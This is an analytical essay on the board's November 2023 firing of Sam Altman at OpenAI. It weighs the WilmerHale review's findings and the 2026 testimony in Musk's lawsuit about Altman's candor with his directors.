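Murati has made the strongest claim about how close OpenAI came to collapse. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that she felt she had to act quickly once she realized the decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which reports her remarks in Chinese, interprets them to mean that the company would not have survived without Altman's return. Her quoted words are about her own actions, though she was trying to bring him back.

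Murati has a reason to make her rescue of OpenAI sound necessary, and she also contributed to the danger. She was the first to sign the employees' letter, and she texted Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had publicly defended the decision, fewer of her colleagues might have threatened to leave. Her judgement is good evidence that OpenAI was in serious danger that weekend, but it doesn't establish that every way of removing Altman would have endangered it. A negotiated exit is largely a transition plan, and according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, Murati said that in hindsight she would have pushed harder for a better one, as well as for more information and transparency.

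The firing's longest-lasting harm was to the board's independence. WIRED reported that Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI if Altman came back, and had vetoed at least two. He described this as giving suggestions, but the firing had given Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, a voice in choosing a board designed to be free of investors.

A failed suspension probably would not have ended worse for the directors than the firing did. Altman would have returned in triumph and they might have had to resign, but both happened after the firing anyway. A negotiated exit could have failed more quietly, with Altman refusing to leave and the directors losing the chance to surprise him.

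### What could the directors have foreseen?

According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the board believed the firing would ease the company's management problems and "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company". Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes Taylor as telling reporters that the directors "didn't anticipate some of the instability". His version fits better with the report that they had expected a campaign from outside the company.

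Sutskever's mistake is the most surprising, because he worked with the staff every day. He said in his deposition that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected strong feelings either way. Reuters reported that he then avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft planned to hire them.

The directors can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict everything that happened. A threat by nine in ten employees to resign is extraordinary, and few people would have guessed that Microsoft could prepare to hire them in a day. The directors also had some reason to expect Murati's support, because she had complained to them about Altman for some time.

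But the directors could have known that serious resistance was possible. Altman was famous, and many employees' wealth was tied to OpenAI's shares. Six years earlier, Uber employees had petitioned for their chief executive even after a damaging inquiry. The directors could also have considered that Microsoft had little need for OpenAI to survive as a company. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI. If the researchers left, Microsoft could hire them and let them continue working with much the same technology.

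Even if the directors had put the chance of a mass walkout at only one in ten, halving it would have been worth a few weeks' delay, because losing most of the researchers would have been a disaster for OpenAI. They could not poll the staff without giving the plan away, but they could have asked Murati whether she would defend the decision in front of her colleagues. If she had hesitated, they would have known they were not ready.

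Governance experts made similar criticisms at the time, without knowing whether Altman deserved to be fired. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, MacLellan (2023) wrote that a board replacing its chief executive should aim for an orderly transition, and that OpenAI's board had presided over chaos. She quotes Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, who thought the directors may have been right about Altman but might have endangered OpenAI's mission by "relinquishing control over the direction of AI".

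### Could the mission justify risking the company?

This comparison has so far treated damage to OpenAI as a harm, but some of the directors may not have seen it that way. Sutskever described a meeting after the firing at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and said so even more directly than that.

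Toner's remark is defensible in principle, though it sounds reckless, because the company is only a means to the nonprofit's mission. If the directors may never risk ruining the business, anyone able to threaten its ruin can overrule them, and they have very little control. Toner also wasn't trying to destroy OpenAI. According to Fortune, she told *The Wall Street Journal* that the aim of firing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

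Sutskever disagreed with her about this case. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which letting the company die would serve the mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. Her summary may not be fair to them, because she was writing to the man they had fired during a fight over his return.

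The disagreement is largely about where the work would have gone if OpenAI had collapsed. Most of the staff were threatening to take their knowledge to Microsoft, where Altman would have led them without a nonprofit board above him. Others might have gone elsewhere. Murati asked Nadella for help in not losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. The directors might have been right to accept OpenAI's destruction if it had meant that nobody built a dangerous system. The collapse might have slowed the work for some months, but it would have moved much of it beyond the nonprofit's control.

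Toner's principle is therefore hard to use in defense of this firing. It would support risking the company if that had a good chance of stopping a chief executive from doing something terrible. The directors had not established that Altman was about to do anything terrible, and his most likely next job was running the same research at Microsoft. A suspension would have kept him, his researchers and their models under the board's authority while the directors found out how serious the problem was.

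## What did the outside review and the later testimony settle?

OpenAI got a proper inquiry into the firing only after Altman was back in charge. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers, who chaired the committee, had interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Hallie Levin and Anjan Sahni, senior partners in the firm's New York office, led the inquiry, which ended in March 2024. Two years later, many of the same people testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

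Neither the review nor the trial produced a verdict on whether the board should have fired Altman. OpenAI published WilmerHale's conclusions with almost none of the evidence behind them. The trial made a lot of evidence public, but the jury did not have to weigh it.

### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, OpenAI executives and advisers to the prior board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers examined the management and governance issues that the directors had heard about, plus others that came up during the review. They should therefore have covered most of Sutskever's memo and been able to question the people he hadn't questioned. But the summary doesn't discuss any specific incident.

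The findings about the directors' motives were mostly favorable. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, and that the announcement of 17 November accurately stated the board's decision and its reasons. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the board "acted in good faith", although that phrase isn't in the summary.

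WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had carried out the firing. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman address their concerns.

The finding that the announcement was accurate means only that the directors honestly stated why they fired Altman, which they could have done even if they were wrong about him.

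WilmerHale also found that the directors had not fired Altman because they were worried about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing its technology, whether its products were safe and secure, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. McCauley later testified that the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India had contributed to the firing. Both can be true, because the directors could object to false information about a safety check without believing that the model was dangerous.

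### Forbidden, permitted or required

The outside review's two most quoted findings are that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These are consistent, because a board can be permitted to fire a CEO without being required to.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct did not mandate removal. Under those findings, the firing was permitted but not required. A board may not remove a chief executive if it lacks the power to do so or acts for an unlawful reason, such as punishing him for reporting a crime. It must remove him if keeping him would breach the directors' own duties, as with an embezzler. In all other cases, the board may choose whether to remove him.

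That leaves open whether the board chose well. Similarly, a surgeon reviewing a colleague's operation might conclude that it was within accepted practice but not necessary, without settling whether it was a good idea.

Some press coverage missed this. Gerut (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary absolved the board while "also finding that the board should not have fired Altman", but WilmerHale made no such finding. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", which is correct, though the word "cleared" could lead readers to think that WilmerHale exonerated him. By contrast, thezvi argued that if *The Wall Street Journal*'s later reporting was accurate, "any responsible board would have voted for Altman's removal", which would make the firing required. He may have a stricter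 idea of a board's duties than WilmerHale did, but he had also seen much less of the evidence.

Both findings reveal little about how serious Altman's conduct was. OpenAI's bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without any stated fault, so almost any sincere decision to fire him would have been within its discretion. Company law rarely forces directors to dismiss someone, so only extreme conduct would "mandate" removal. WilmerHale could have reached the same findings about a chief executive who was merely forgetful or one who had told his board a serious lie.

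### Did the review find no lies?

WilmerHale's second finding, that removal was not required, is a doubtful basis for concluding that it found no lies. Some readers draw that conclusion because they assume that lying to the board would require removal, but some of the boards in Larcker and Tayan's study kept chief executives who had lied.

The summary doesn't define "mandate" either. If WilmerHale used the word to mean "legally require," it could have found that Altman lied and still written that sentence. It could also have found that he told the directors something untrue but been unable to establish whether he knew that.

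The wording is still slight evidence in Altman's favor, because a firm that had uncovered a deliberate lie about safety approvals might have hesitated to use it. Suppose WilmerHale would have written the sentence nine times out of ten if it had found no deliberate lie, and five times out of ten if it had found one. Reading the sentence should then multiply our odds that the firm found none by 1.8. That would matter to someone who was undecided, but it shouldn't outweigh sworn testimony from people who were there.

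The summary also does not say that Altman was candid with the board. He had lost his job over an accusation that he was not, and the new board wanted to show full confidence in him, so OpenAI had every reason to publish such a finding if WilmerHale had made one. It published instead that his conduct did not require his removal, which is a much weaker defense. Lawyers often prefer narrow wording, and the committee may have wanted to avoid calling the former directors wrong. Even so, this omission seems at least as telling as the choice of the word "mandate".

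### Who was marking the work?

OpenAI never released a full report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations WilmerHale confirmed, rejected or could not resolve. The committee released the summary and presumably had a large say in its contents. WilmerHale would probably have objected if the summary had misstated its findings, but it had no duty to volunteer unflattering findings.

The committee also started in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. If WilmerHale had told them that he had to go, they would have had to fire him again, a few months after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave over the first firing. In March 2024 they recommended that the full board endorse the rehiring of 21 November.

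D'Angelo and Taylor also had business ties to OpenAI. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald noted that D'Angelo's company, Quora, and Taylor's start-up, Sierra, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. But D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, so he had interests on both sides.

The committee had already backed Altman, so its confidence in him is weaker evidence than the same conclusion would be from people who were free to reject him. That doesn't mean the review was a sham, since Toner and McCauley were among the directors who had asked Taylor and Summers to serve, and both women gave evidence to WilmerHale.

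Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained about "people with an agenda" leaking information. He also apologized for how he had handled a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have done "with more grace and care", but he did not concede that he had misled anybody.

### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley defended the firing in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024. Reuters reported that they stood by the decision because the board had a duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". They thought that events since then were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in governing itself, and cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. They concluded more broadly that governments needed to regulate AI companies.

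Taylor and Summers replied four days later. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation but did "not accept the claims" Toner and McCauley had made about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that both women had given WilmerHale "ample input", and they regretted that Toner kept revisiting matters the review had examined thoroughly.

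The reply by Taylor and Summers goes further than the WilmerHale finding it relies on. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing, but Taylor and Summers claimed that no safety concern of any kind justified it. If Altman made a false report about the GPT-4 approvals, that would be a concern about safety oversight.

More importantly, Taylor and Summers mostly answered an accusation that Toner had not made. Her main complaint was that Altman had been dishonest with the board. The list they quoted from the summary covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not to directors. They vouched for how Altman had treated them over six months and defended the launch of ChatGPT, but did not claim that he had told the previous board the truth.

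The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, doubted that their article was written in good faith. He thought the former directors had shown good faith by giving up their seats and restoring Altman when the company was in danger of falling apart. He is probably right that the directors acted in good faith, and by Taylor's own account WilmerHale agreed, but they could still have been mistaken about Altman.

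Taylor and Summers also had a fair complaint. Toner and McCauley had already given their account to investigators who could check it, the investigators had reported, and Toner was now repeating it in public without publishing any documents. Each side was in effect asking readers to trust its account of evidence it would not show them, until Musk's lawyers obtained depositions and documents.

### Why the firing came up in Musk's lawsuit

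The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, and the court admitted hundreds of documents, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. Musk claimed that he had given OpenAI $38 million for a specific charitable purpose, the safe and open development of AI for humanity's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had betrayed that purpose for profit. His claim did not concern whether Altman had kept his directors informed in 2022 and 2023.

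The firing came up mainly because both sides were trying to discredit each other's leading witnesses. OpenAI's lawyers presented Musk as a jealous competitor, while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, presented Altman as a liar who had repeatedly deceived his board, co-founders and staff. The directors' testimony was well suited to Molo's argument.

Molo also put some of it to Altman directly. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, then asked whether Altman had misled people in business. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo pointed out that this did not answer the question and asked again. Altman said, "I do not think so."

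Seven former colleagues is a lot, but the count is Molo's. The best-known critics had also shared their impressions of Altman with each other before the firing, so their opinions are not independent.

### Who testified, and what they stood to gain

Almost everyone who spoke about Altman's candor had a stake in the answer.

| Witness | On Altman's candor | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley, former directors | The board could not trust what he told it | Defending a decision that cost them their seats |
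| Sutskever, former chief scientist | Had gathered evidence of dishonesty for about a year | Wanted Altman out, but holds about $7 billion of OpenAI |
| Murati, former technology chief | He was sometimes deceptive with executives | Runs another AI company; had helped to bring him back |
| Zilis, former director | The whole board objected to the silence over ChatGPT | Close to Musk |
| Schizer, governance expert | A board cannot accept unreliable information | Paid by Musk's side; no firsthand knowledge |
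| Taylor, current chair | Forthright with the present board | Chairs the board that kept Altman |
| Altman | Did not try to deceive anyone | His job and reputation |

Harrison Dupré's *Under Oath* mentions that Murati's company is Thinking Machines Lab. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists Zilis as one of Musk's co-plaintiffs, so she was more than a sympathetic witness.

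The two sides had even more at stake than their witnesses. Musk owns xAI, a rival AI company. Taylor testified that a group led by xAI had tried to buy OpenAI's nonprofit in February 2025, six months after Musk sued. Musk sought about $150 billion, payable to the nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and hoped to sell shares to the public as early as that year, Wang noted, so it badly needed its chief executive to look honest.

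Testimony can still be useful when every witness has an interest, especially where an answer hurt the side it might have been expected to help. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked much of his memo. Murati said her complaints were about management and not safety, which was unhelpful to Musk's lawyers. These answers are more reliable than the general statements about Altman's character, which each witness could be expected to make.

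The testimony is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because OpenAI's lawyers had little reason to contest each claim about what Altman had told his directors. They were defending a case about a charitable trust, and their best argument was that Musk had sued too late. Long arguments over the GPT-4 approvals would only have kept the subject in front of the jury. OpenAI therefore did not concede an allegation merely by leaving it unanswered in court. Lawyers also choose which parts of a recorded deposition to play, so jurors did not necessarily hear the answers that would have put the rest in context.

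### What the jury was asked

The verdict form had eight questions, and the first ones were about timing, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI on 5 August 2024. The judge set a three-year limit for the breach of charitable trust claim, so the jurors had to decide whether, before 5 August 2021, Musk knew or should have known that he had a claim. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, which moved the date to August 2022. Both dates fall before the launch of ChatGPT.

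On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Chakraborty explains that this finding meant they had to skip the rest of the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether Altman or Brockman had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not decide whether Musk's own conduct should bar him from winning, as OpenAI argued. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that argument concerned his attempts to hire away OpenAI's employees.

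The verdict form had no question about whether Altman had been candid with his board or whether the directors were right to fire him. Jurors could have found that Musk sued too late whether they believed Toner's deposition or Altman's testimony.

An earlier version of Musk's case would have come a little closer to the question of Altman's candor. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* shows that Musk had also accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of two kinds of fraud, and that the judge refused to dismiss those claims before trial. They were no longer in the case when the jury deliberated. Even a fraud verdict would have concerned promises to a donor rather than reports to a board.

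Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If Musk had won, she would have decided the remedies in a second phase, including whether to remove Altman. The evidence about his candor might have mattered a good deal then, because she would have had to consider whether he was fit to keep running a company that a charity controls.

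Musk said he would appeal. If he succeeds, the courts may have to decide whether OpenAI betrayed a charitable trust, but they still won't have to decide whether its directors treated Altman fairly or judged him correctly. The most useful evidence on the directors' decision is probably the safety panel's record of which GPT-4 features it had approved and when, but that record has apparently never been published.
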